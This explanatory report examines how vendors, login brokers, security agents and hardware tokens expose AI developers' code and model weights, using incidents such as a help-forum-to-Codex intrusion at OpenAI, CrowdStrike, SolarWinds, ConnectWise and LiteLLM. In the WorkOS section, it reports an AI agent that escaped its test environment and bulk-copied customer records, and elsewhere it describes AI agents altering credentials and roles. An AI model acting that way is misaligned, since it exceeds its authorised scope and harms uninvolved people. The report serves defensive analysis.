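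A company may require passkeys at its identity provider and still leave an older login page open on the application itself. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to get into the accounts of dozens of customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. Okta explains that many of these accounts did not require a second factor, because the customer had never connected them to an identity provider or because a direct login still worked alongside single sign-on. The accounts that had been forgotten often belonged to former employees or old automated services. To know how well single sign-on protects an application, an AI developer therefore has to check whether there is any other way in.

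### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm, started from OpenAI's public help forum and got into its private code repository. *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) lists each step.

The forum runs on software from Discourse, which also hosts it. Visitors can log in with their OpenAI accounts, and the forum relies on OpenAI's login service to confirm who they are. OpenAI should not need to trust the forum with much in return, since a forum only needs a name to put on each post.

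The researchers took control of the forum through a flaw in an image-decoding library. The library came with Debian, the version of Linux on which Discourse builds its software, and was not something Discourse had chosen directly. The library's developers had already changed the faulty code, but Debian's package did not yet include the fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, points out that the library is not in Discourse's own list of dependencies, so a scan of that list would have missed it. Even a careful review of Discourse as a supplier might not have led OpenAI to such an indirect dependency.

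A flaw in OpenAI's login service allowed the researchers to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) If the service had worked properly, the damage would have stopped at the forum. OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw, according to The Hacker News, but OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), a summary of a SecurityWeek report, outlines it: the login tokens carried more permissions than they should have.

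This identity flaw was OpenAI's. Discourse was responsible for the server the researchers broke into, but it did not control what OpenAI's tokens could do elsewhere. Cornelißen reports that, according to the researchers, a break-in at any other service that used the same login would have had the same result.

Some OpenAI employees had logged in to the forum, and at least one had connected Codex to the company's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) in OpenAI's main internal repository. They chose a harmless change as proof so that they would not have to read any confidential code.

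| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request, update their report and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the login flaw |
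| 28 July | Discourse publishes a security notice with a fix for the forum software |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays the researchers $6,500 |

OpenAI fixed the flaw about 14 hours after the report, which is fast, especially on a weekend. According to OffSeq, the company narrowed the tokens' permissions and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. But the flaw was still open that afternoon, three and a half hours after the report, when the researchers used it to enter the employee's account. Outsiders cannot tell how long the flaw had existed before July.

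Most of the details come from Hacktron, which sells security services and benefits from a good story. But OpenAI confirmed the fix and paid for the finding, so the central claim is well supported. OpenAI's review, as OffSeq summarises it, found limited read access to the repository's metadata and commits, the records of individual code changes. The researchers said they did not examine the source code, which is consistent with the review because Codex probably had to read something in the repository to prepare a change. The researchers believed they could also have reached employees' Slack messages and email through other connected services, but nobody has confirmed access to Slack.

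Nobody demonstrated access to model weights. Developers normally keep weights in separate storage, and in a 2024 description of its research systems, OpenAI said that access to this storage required further approvals. A code repository could still help a thief, because it probably contains the model architecture needed to run stolen weights. Training jobs also run the company's code, so a malicious change that passed review might eventually run on servers that can read the weights. The researchers proposed a change but did not try to get it approved, so the test did not show whether OpenAI's reviewers would have caught a malicious one.

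The kind of address restriction that protected Okta would probably not have helped here. The employee had approved Codex, and Codex contacted GitHub, so the request would have come from the expected address. Tying the token to Codex would have failed for the same reason. Requiring a fresh login before each change to the code might have stopped the researchers, but it would also make a coding agent much less useful, because such an agent is meant to work while its user does something else.

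Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* for separating community logins from the accounts that employees use for work. This seems right, and it is easy to do. Employees don't need to answer questions on a public forum from accounts that can change the company's code. Separate accounts would have protected the repository even if OpenAI had never found the flaw in its tokens.

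In a comment on the $6,500 award, OpenAI said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum on Discourse's servers, and that the payment "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI has a reasonable case, because one company cannot normally give strangers permission to attack another company's computers. However, the exclusion meant that researchers who followed the rules could examine OpenAI's login service but could not test the source of the danger, which was that someone might take over a vendor's server connected to it.

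Trent also objects to the size of the payment, since a criminal buyer would have offered far more for a way into OpenAI's code. Finding one may not take much money. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help write their attack on the forum, and they reached the repository less than 72 hours after first looking at the forum software. Trent says the models cost under $3,000 for their wider campaign, which also covered Slack, Meta and others. Cornelißen reports that, as far as the researchers know, Shopify was the only company they tested that noticed anything.

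OpenAI can use the same kind of tool for defence. In his essay *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman describes how the company uses its own models to look for attack paths, including accounts with too many privileges and unintended trust between systems. Such a search should find links like the one from the forum to employees' Codex accounts, but that link is hard to find because the search has to cover a vendor's server, a login service and a setting that an individual employee chose.

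### What a login broker does

Large companies often refuse to buy software that does not work with their identity provider. Okta, for example, requires single sign-on from the suppliers of all its own critical cloud applications. A small software firm that wants such customers can build and maintain connections to Okta, Entra ID, Google and many other providers, each of which works slightly differently, or it can pay a broker to do this. Customers that insist on single sign-on to reduce their risk may therefore depend on a broker they did not choose.

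Suppose an engineer at an AI developer logs in to a bug-tracking product that uses a broker. The product sends the engineer's browser to the broker, which identifies the engineer's company from the email address and sends the browser on to that company's identity provider. The identity provider checks the engineer's passkey and returns a signed assertion. The broker verifies the signature and sends the product its own confirmation that the engineer has logged in. The product relies on this confirmation and usually does not check the identity provider's signature itself.

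WorkOS, which lists OpenAI as a customer, sells this service to companies that make software for businesses. It also sells a tool that notifies a product when employees join or leave a business that uses it, and a portal where that business's IT staff can connect their identity provider.

### The WorkOS incident

On 25 October 2026, an AI agent got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and support staff used to look up customers. Five days later it copied records in bulk. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a security researcher who was running tests with ARTEX, a framework that Okta believes others used to probe its customers that autumn. The agent had escaped from its isolated test environment, and the researcher had not meant it to contact WorkOS.

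WorkOS names four controls that failed. The tool was reachable from the internet, although only employees should have been able to connect to it. It accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant for their own machines. It did not limit how quickly a user could request records. WorkOS's monitoring also did not detect the agent for five days, until an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the bulk copying had finished.

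Most of WorkOS's internal tools had already moved to a newer platform with stronger protections, but this one had not. It was also a connected application that collected data from the company's customer database, support system and customer communications, so anyone who got into the tool could read material from all of them. WorkOS had to fix the tool and replace the credentials for those services.

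The agent obtained names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with account histories and summaries or excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers. It also obtained information about how customers used WorkOS's products, including whether their login connections were working. An impostor who knew that a company's login connection had been failing could use that as a believable reason to ask its IT staff for help.

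The incident appears not to have affected WorkOS's login service. The company's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had reached its production services or the data of the applications that use them. An outside forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only sales and support data. The breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI later removed from its products, also exposed no passwords or login tokens.

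The researcher came forward after the first notice and supplied technical evidence, which the forensics firm matched against WorkOS's logs. The explanation of who did it is therefore well supported, but the assurance that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody depends largely on the researcher's word. Before the researcher came forward, the incident looked like a hostile attack, and *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped it with other hacks disclosed at about the same time. A malicious intruder could have found the same tool with the same predictable credential.

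### If the login service itself had failed

An attacker who controlled WorkOS's login service might have been able to confirm logins that never took place. A product that relied on the service would then have given the attacker access to any user's account. The attacker might also have changed a customer's settings so that WorkOS accepted a different identity provider, much as the intruder at 1Password tried to do inside Okta. The number of products and customers the attacker could reach would depend on how WorkOS separates them and protects its signing keys.

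If OpenAI uses WorkOS to log in its business customers, the attacker could have entered those customers' accounts and read their conversations and files. That would have been a serious breach, but no public evidence connects WorkOS to OpenAI's model weights.

An AI developer could also be exposed without buying anything from WorkOS. In the bug-tracking example, the developer chose the product and the product's maker chose the broker, which makes the broker a fourth party to the developer. An attacker who controlled the broker could log in to the product as the engineer. If the developer had also given the product permission to read or change its code, the attacker could use that permission to reach the repository. The developer's passkeys and rules about approved laptops would not stop the false login, because it would never go through the developer's identity provider.

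The developer could find such a login by comparing the product's records with those of its identity provider, as it would to detect a forged SAML assertion. But the product's records belong to the supplier. Okta asks its critical suppliers to let customers retrieve security logs automatically, and notes that some technology providers still have not adopted such basic measures. The developer would have to ask a supplier like that for the records, and would first need a reason to suspect something was wrong.

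## Endpoint agents, remote management tools and security scanners

Comparing login records helps only when the attacker had to log in. Endpoint agents, remote management tools and security scanners can give a vendor access to its customers' systems without any employee logging in. Endpoint agents watch for intruders, IT staff use remote management tools to install software and repair computers remotely, and engineers use scanners to check code for known flaws before releasing it. These products need broad access to work, so a customer cannot remove the danger simply by refusing them permissions.

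### Why this software needs so much access

An operating system keeps ordinary programs apart from each other and from its core, the kernel, which controls memory, files and hardware. A program started by an employee can read that employee's files, but it cannot watch everything else on the machine, and malware with administrator rights could shut it down. Security vendors therefore place part of the agent inside the kernel or close to it. On Windows, many agents install a driver, which runs in the kernel. Windows notifies the driver when a program starts or opens a file, and the driver can block the action before it happens.

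Apple has moved endpoint security products out of the kernel on Macs. On Linux, which most AI servers run, many agents now use small programs that the kernel checks before loading. This makes crashes less likely, but the agents still have enough privilege to see nearly everything that happens on the machine.

A remote management tool needs full control because the IT staff who use it have to change settings and run scripts on hundreds of computers without visiting them. Many smaller companies leave this work to a managed service provider, which looks after the computers of many clients. An attacker who takes over the provider's management server can reach every machine it controls. In 2021, for example, a ransomware gang exploited Kaseya's management software to compromise 60 of the company's direct customers and, through them, about 1,500 other businesses, according to the cybersecurity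 news site The Record.

Security scanners often run in a company's build system, the servers that automatically test, package and publish its software. Those servers need secret keys to publish anything, and a scanner that shares their environment can often read the keys, even though its job is only to read code.

### How instructions reach the machine

An endpoint agent records events, such as a program starting or a connection to an unfamiliar address, and sends them to the vendor's cloud, where the vendor compares them with activity at its other customers. Customers accept the constant connection largely because the vendor can turn an attack on one of them into a detection rule that protects the rest within hours. The vendor sends new rules in small content files, often several times a day, and new versions of the agent program less often.

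The customer's security staff can use a web console to see alerts, cut a machine off from the network or collect a file from it. Many products also let them run commands on the machine.

An attacker can therefore get control of an agent through the vendor's update system or the customer's console. The console is probably the easier target, because a stolen administrator session may be enough, even if the vendor has made no mistakes. The update system is harder to break into, but it reaches every customer. Vendors sign their updates and agents check the signatures, which stops anyone from altering a file on its way to the customer. Signing doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the vendor's build system, because the malicious update would carry the vendor's genuine signature.

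Either route would let the attacker run code on every machine the channel reaches. On an engineer's laptop, this code could copy session tokens from the browser and any cloud or server login keys stored on the disk. Plenty of other software runs with high privilege, but taking over a security agent would also let the attacker add an exception to its rules so that the theft raised no alert, or read existing alerts to find out how much the security team had noticed.

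### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The best measure of how quickly an agent's update channel works is CrowdStrike's accident of 19 July 2024. The company sent its Windows customers a faulty content file, which crashed about 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's estimate.

According to CrowdStrike's review, the file contained a detection rule that used 21 input values, but the agent's code supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because earlier rules had never used the last value, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let the new file through. When the agent tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have. Because the agent ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows, whereas an ordinary program would have crashed alone. The agent also starts early when a computer boots, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

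CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but IT staff had to manually repair many of the machines that had already downloaded it. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. By 25 July, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the agent program so that others would find the bugs first, and many customers thought this protected them against this kind of failure. But those settings did not apply to content files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once because a new detection rule is most useful when it arrives quickly.

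CrowdStrike afterwards added the missing check to the agent, tested content files more thoroughly and began releasing them in stages, starting with a small group of machines. It also let customers choose how soon to receive the files. Microsoft now requires the security vendors in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually, and in 2025 it began giving them a way to run their products outside the kernel.

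Staged releases are very good at catching a file that crashes computers, because the damage shows within minutes. They are less useful against an attacker, who would want the machines to keep running normally. A malicious update could pass through every stage if it stayed inactive for a few days. If the vendor's system can send files to a chosen customer, an attacker interested in one AI developer could send the update to that developer alone, and the vendor would see no pattern across other customers.

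The content file affected only Windows. The Linux servers that developers normally use to train and run their models would have kept working, but the engineers who maintain those servers might have been unable to start their laptops.

### The SolarWinds update

Hackers working for Russian intelligence broke into the build system of SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors companies' networks, and added a backdoor to Orion updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual and released them between March and June 2020. Administrators had often given Orion the passwords to the equipment it monitored, which an intruder on an Orion server could use to get into that equipment.

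The backdoor waited for up to two weeks before making contact, and it checked for security products on the machine. It then sent back basic information about the network, which the hackers used to pick the organisations they wanted. At some of them, the hackers went on to forge SAML assertions and read cloud email.

SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the hackers had gone beyond this initial compromise, less than 1% of the total. That low rate is much less reassuring for an AI developer than for an ordinary customer, because the hackers chose those organisations for their value, and a government that wanted model weights would presumably target the few companies that have them first.

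The security company FireEye uncovered the campaign in December 2020, after the hackers had stolen some of the company's testing tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account for multi-factor login. By December, the first tampered updates had been in use for about nine months.

### BeyondTrust and the US Treasury

BeyondTrust, which had warned Okta about stolen sessions in 2023, was itself breached in December 2024. It sells a remote support service that lets help-desk staff see and control an employee's computer. Attackers used a stolen BeyondTrust key to get past the service's security, then got into workstations in the main offices of the US Treasury and read unclassified documents.

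BeyondTrust told the Treasury about the breach on 8 December. The Treasury informed Congress on 30 December and blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers of the cloud service. Its investigation found that the attackers had used a flaw in another company's application to enter one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts, where they obtained the key. The Treasury had no contract with that company and no obvious reason to know about it.

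The attackers reached the Treasury's computers with a tool that its staff used for legitimate support, so the Treasury's own logins hardly mattered. Remote sessions at odd hours might have revealed the attack, but the Treasury had approved the program itself.

At an AI developer, the same access would have let an attacker watch a researcher's screen and use whatever the researcher had open. Access to an administrator's workstation would have been worse. Either way, the attacker would still have had to get past any approval rules for the stored weights.

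### The ConnectWise backup credential

A vendor can have this sort of power without a program on the customer's machines. ConnectWise makes remote management software, but in October 2026 Storm-0940 got in through the company's cloud backup service, formerly SkyKick, which managed service providers run for their clients.

A backup service needs read access to everything it copies, including mailboxes, files, chat and the company's user directory, and write access to restore it. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that anyone who holds the backup application's credential has the same access in every tenant that has approved the application. The credential was in ConnectWise's own Microsoft tenant, so customers could not have protected it, however strong their own login security was. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached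 Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) adds that the application gave itself the Global Administrator role, which carries more power than copying files should require.

*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the group first tried to guess passwords, targeting 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. The next day, 15 October, it began using the ConnectWise credential. Huntress, a security firm, saw the backup application requesting access from a rented server instead of its usual Azure addresses, and moving from one customer to the next every few seconds. By the evening of 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. The two campaigns had different targets, but the contrast still shows why a state group would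 attack a backup vendor.

Microsoft's post *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes much of the campaign's speed to ARTEX, an AI framework for penetration testing. The group used it to reach more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft did not give a count of victims, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

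In some tenants, the AI agents then mapped the directory, changed applications' credentials and altered groups and privileged roles. Disconnecting the backup product was not enough for these customers to recover, because the agents might have left themselves another way in. The customers also had to look for every change made since 15 October, as they would after any break-in with administrator access.

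ConnectWise shut the whole service down on 17 October. Its technology chief, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026, *ConnectWise CTO*) that more than 2,300 partner firms lost the service, which did not fully return until 28 October. ConnectWise replaced all its service keys and found no sign that the attackers had entered its other products. It also turned on two-factor login for a few test accounts that lacked it.

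Raissipour admitted that ConnectWise could not see what had happened in its customers' tenants, because an attacker posing as the backup application could connect to Microsoft directly. He also argued that people reading logs can no longer keep up with attacks run by AI. ConnectWise benefits from this argument because it makes the breach sound harder to prevent. But an analyst didn't need to read logs quickly to notice a backup service connecting from a new IP address, and an automatic rule could have blocked the connection. Okta's IP address restriction blocked the thieves who had its Drift token in this way.

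There is no public evidence that the group entered an AI developer's tenant. Backup services sold through managed service providers mostly suit smaller businesses, so a developer's suppliers are more likely to use one than the developer itself. A developer that did connect such a product to the tenant that controls its Azure storage would give the backup vendor administrator access to the accounts that hold the weights, and its security team might think of the vendor only as an email backup provider.

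### An insider at CrowdStrike

Attackers can also pay someone who works at the vendor. In November 2025, a criminal group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published pictures of CrowdStrike's internal dashboards, including a link to its Okta login panel. The group claimed it had broken in through Gainsight. CrowdStrike denied this and said an insider had photographed a computer screen and passed the pictures on. Information Age's *CrowdStrike fires insider for working with hackers* reports that the company had dismissed the person in October.

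Arghire reports in *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* that the hackers claimed to have paid $25,000 for data, access to CrowdStrike's systems and authentication cookies, a kind of session token. CrowdStrike says that nobody compromised its systems and that customers remained protected. The hackers have exaggerated before and CrowdStrike has a reputation to protect, so neither account is strong evidence on its own. The published pictures show only that somebody with access was willing to sell it. They do not show that this person could have sent an update or a command to any customer, which very few employees at a well-run vendor can do.

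The $25,000 price is still worrying, if the hackers reported it truthfully, because it is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. An AI developer can vet its own staff and watch for unusual behaviour, but it has to rely on the vendor to do the same for the vendor's staff, whose identities the developer generally does not know.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

In March 2026, a hacking group known as TeamPCP distributed a malicious version of Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. This started a chain of break-ins that led to a supplier of several AI developers.

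One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets an application send requests to models from many companies. LiteLLM's founders explain in Dholakia and Jaff (2026), *Security Townhall Updates*, how the scanner led to the theft of their publishing credentials. Their build system automatically installed the latest version of Trivy without anyone checking it first. It ran the scan in the same environment as the steps that published new releases. The publishing credentials were stored there permanently, so the malicious scanner could read them.

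On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. The founders found no malicious code in LiteLLM's main source code, so a customer who reviewed it would not have detected the attack.

The malicious versions ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Trend Micro, a security company, found that they searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets, installed a persistent backdoor and included tools for spreading through Kubernetes clusters. The ability to spread this way is more relevant to model weights than the theft of a few passwords, because OpenAI's research servers ran on Kubernetes in 2024.

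Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to the attack on LiteLLM and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor has not confirmed what the data contained. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, Meta paused its projects with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data.

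The evidence linking Trivy to LiteLLM is strong because LiteLLM's founders described their own mistakes in detail and outside investigators reached the same conclusion. The link to Mercor is credible, but it rests on Mercor's confirmation and press reports, which include few technical details, so it is hard to say how the attackers got from a malicious Python package to the data they claim to have.

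Estimates of the wider damage have also changed. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported the security firm CloudSEK's count of organisations that the malicious LiteLLM versions might have exposed. CloudSEK warned that the count did not prove that each had been breached. Two days later, SecurityWeek reported that over 95% of these organisations had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, probably through the security scanner Trivy.

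The AI developers are known to have lost at most training data held by a supplier, Mercor. That data could show a competitor a good deal about how a company improves its models, but Mercor had no need to hold the weights. The weights would be in more direct danger if a developer ran a compromised scanner in its own build system. The attacker could then steal a key that opens cloud storage, or one that allows changes to the code that training jobs run.

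#### A second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM moved its security scans away from the publishing step, began replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones and worked on signing its releases so that users could verify them. Attackers still managed to get a malicious version released on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM acknowledges in its posts on the incident that its own release system built, signed and published it. Users who checked the signature would have found it valid.

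This time the breach came through a leaked key rather than the scanner. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. Months later an attacker used it to enter the tool and take a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

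The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads, although automated systems often download the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. This suggests the attacker wanted to run models at the victims' expense, which is a more common crime than stealing weights. But an attacker looking for weights could have used the same credentials to check what storage they gave access to.

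### Laptops and the servers that hold weights

Even after so many break-ins, it would be a mistake for an AI developer to remove this software from most of its machines. None of these attackers got in by sending a malicious update through an endpoint agent like CrowdStrike's, whereas criminals and state hackers often break into unprotected laptops. Removing the agents would protect the developer against a rare attack but make common ones harder to detect. The developer would also lose evidence it needed afterwards, such as a record of which programs ran on a researcher's laptop on the day someone stole a session token.

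A developer can replace a permanent remote support connection with one that an employee has to approve each time, and it can deny a scanner access to publishing keys while still scanning the same code. An endpoint agent is harder to restrict because it can't do its job without the deep access that makes it dangerous.

The balance also depends on the machine.

| | Employee's laptop | Server that reads model weights |
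|---|---|---|
| What an attacker with control of the agent finds | Session tokens, code, messages, perhaps cloud keys | Weights that the server has already decrypted |
| What still stands in the way | Approval rules for storage, and the size of the files | Mainly limits on outgoing traffic |
| Normal activity | Varied, with new websites and programs every day | A small set of programs doing repetitive work |
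| Other evidence of a break-in | Login records, and little else when the laptop is at home | Network, storage and cloud records kept on other systems |

Few other tools could do the endpoint agent's job on a laptop, because employees open attachments, install programs and browse the web there. An attacker who controlled the agent on a researcher's laptop could act as that researcher, but would still have to request access to the weights and find a way to move them.

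On an inference server, the weights are already in memory, so an attacker with enough privilege may not need to request them. An endpoint agent is also less useful there because the server runs few programs, and the developer can block any that are not on an approved list, as Anthropic's published controls provide for. The developer can also look for strange behaviour in network records without giving an outside company control of the machine. However, an attacker who changed a program in memory might produce normal-looking traffic for a while, and an agent on the server would be more likely to detect the change.

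A reasonable compromise is to run an agent that can report from these servers but cannot accept remote commands, and to delay its updates until they have run elsewhere for some days. This slows protection against new attacks. The developer also has to trust that the vendor's "report only" setting limits what the program can do, since an update might change the setting.

A developer that allows outgoing traffic only to approved destinations has to approve the cloud of its endpoint agent's vendor, or the agent cannot send its reports. An attacker who controlled that cloud could then use it to receive stolen data. The developer could make this much slower by routing the reports through its own relay and capping how much data may pass. The cap could be low without blocking the agent's normal reports, which are tiny compared with a frontier model.

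## Hardware login tokens

The maker of a hardware token has much less control over a customer than the vendor of an endpoint agent does, because the token does little except help an employee log in. How much control the maker has depends mainly on where the token's secret comes from. Makers usually put the secret into tokens that display codes, but a FIDO2 key (the kind that holds passkeys) creates its own.

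### One login with each design

SecurID, from the US security company RSA, is the best-known token that displays codes. Each token leaves the factory with a clock and its own secret number, called a seed, and combines the seed with the current time to calculate the code. To log in, an employee types a username, a PIN and the code, and the company's login server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. Authenticator apps on phones generally work the same way, except that the login service creates the seed and no token maker has it.

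An employee first registers a FIDO2 key with the identity provider. The key creates a pair of numbers, sends the provider the public one and keeps the private one. At each login, the employee touches the key, which signs the provider's challenge, and the provider checks the signature with the public number. The public number cannot produce signatures, so a thief who copied all the provider's public numbers couldn't use them to log in as anyone.

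W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard that browsers follow, requires the browser to tell the key which website is making the request, so the key responds only to the real site. The latest version became a full standard on 25 August 2026, and PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026) describes how a company can now use one passkey across related web addresses. This is convenient for shops with sites in several countries, but it adds a small risk for staff logins because an attacker who took over any of the related addresses could request a genuine signature.

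### The SecurID theft

On 17 March 2011, RSA told customers in an open letter that intruders had taken information about SecurID. RSA said it was confident that the information did not "enable a successful direct attack" on customers, but warned that someone could use it in a broader attack. The letter did not describe the information, so customers could not tell how far to trust their tokens. Months later, the analyst Richard Stiennon complained in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* that RSA still had not told customers enough for them to protect themselves.

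In May or early June, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin found an intruder in its network using a business partner's login, including the partner's SecurID token. Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, admits in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) that his team almost missed the intruder, who looked like a new person in the department. Alarms went off when the intruder began collecting data unrelated to the partner's work. Adegbite says Lockheed lost no information, but he was promoting Lockheed's own defensive system at the time, and there is no independent account of what the intruder reached.

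RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used its stolen information against Lockheed, but again did not say what the information was. Seeds are the most likely answer. Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, reasoned that the intruder could have imitated a token only with enough data to predict its codes, and the security company Sophos also saw growing evidence that the seeds were no longer secret. The attackers would still have needed to find out who had which token and get that person's PIN, perhaps by phishing, which would explain why RSA had written of a broader attack.

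General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, blamed China for the theft in a Senate hearing the following year, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). He added in his written testimony, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), that intruders had breached "some" organisations outside the Defense Department soon after the theft. In June 2011 RSA had known of only one confirmed case, so some victims may never have come forward.

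RSA offered new tokens to customers who used SecurID mainly to protect intellectual property and company networks. It offered extra login monitoring instead to banks and others with many scattered users. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) described the offer of new tokens as covering nearly all of the 40 million in use, but the letter it printed made a narrower offer. Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, and Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced. The new tokens and monitoring cost RSA's parent company $66 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*.

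RSA believed the attackers broke in to get its customers' defence secrets. An AI developer that relied on code tokens would be an equally attractive target today, and a thief who had the seeds for those tokens could imitate the token of any employee whose PIN they knew.

This exact theft cannot happen with FIDO2 keys, because the maker has no collection of customers' secrets. Someone who broke into Yubico might steal designs or customer lists, but would find nothing there that could sign a login for a customer's employee. The customer does have to trust that each key creates unpredictable secrets and does not leak them, which is hard to check from outside.

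### The phishing attack on Cloudflare

An employee can also type a token's code into a fake login page, whoever made the token. Attackers tried to exploit this at Cloudflare on 20 July 2022. Cloudflare (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received text messages in less than a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's Okta login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to notice it.

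Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, which immediately sent the passwords to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code. At a company that used codes, the attackers could have entered the code on the real login page before it expired. But Cloudflare required a FIDO2 key for every application, and the fake page could not get a usable signature from one, so the attackers failed when they tried to use the passwords. Attackers breached Twilio, a communications company, in a very similar attack at around the same time.

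Cloudflare wrote the account partly to sell its own products, but the evidence that the keys work is unusually direct. The attackers had working passwords, and Cloudflare's logs showed their login attempts failing at the step that required a hardware key. Cloudflare adds that neither it nor Google has seen a successful phishing attack since introducing the keys.

The fake page was also set up to download remote-access software, although no employee got that far. A hardware key would have helped little if the software had run, since an attacker who controls a laptop can use the sessions its owner has already opened.

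### What the maker of a FIDO2 key still controls

| Part | What an attacker who controlled it could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, the program inside the key | Make new keys create predictable secrets | If the key accepts no updates, the attacker cannot change keys already in use |
| Attestation key, which signs a statement of the token's make and model | Build a fake that passes as genuine | Somebody still has to register the fake |
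| Cryptographic library, often from the chip's supplier | Use a flaw in it to recover private keys | Some flaws work only with the token in hand |
| Packaging and delivery | Swap tokens before employees receive them | Tamper-evident packaging, and a check of the attestation |

Attestation lets a company accept only token models it trusts. To stop websites from tracking individual users, makers give the same attestation certificate to a large batch of tokens. SandboxAQ's *To attest or not to attest, this is the question* puts the minimum at 100,000 devices. If an attacker extracts the attestation key from one of them, a company cannot reject the attacker's fakes by their certificate without also rejecting the whole batch. A copied attestation key does not open anyone's account, but fake tokens swapped for real ones would be much harder to spot because they would pass the attestation check.

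Packaging gives some protection against swapped tokens. *Webauthn Attestation and OpenSource Keys* (2023) recommends the YubiKey 5 partly because it comes in tamper-evident packaging and has a case that nobody can open without destroying it. The packaging protects a company only if employees know what it should look like and report any damage.

### Flaws in a shared chip

Until 2024, the YubiKey 5 relied on a cryptographic library from Infineon, the company that makes its chip. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed that someone who had the key in hand for a few minutes could copy a private key from it. The flaw was in how the library calculated signatures. Each signature contains two numbers, r and s, and the second is

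s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is a digest of the message, d is the private key, N is a public constant, and k is a random number the token uses only once. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to find d. Infineon's library took more or less time to calculate k⁻¹, the inverse of k, depending on the numbers involved. Roche measured these differences from the chip's faint electromagnetic signals.

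In the scenario Roche describes, the attacker steals the victim's password, takes the YubiKey, opens its case to make the measurements and returns it before the owner notices. The calculations afterwards took about a day, but Roche thinks further work could cut that to less than an hour. The attacker can then log in to that account until the owner cancels the key.

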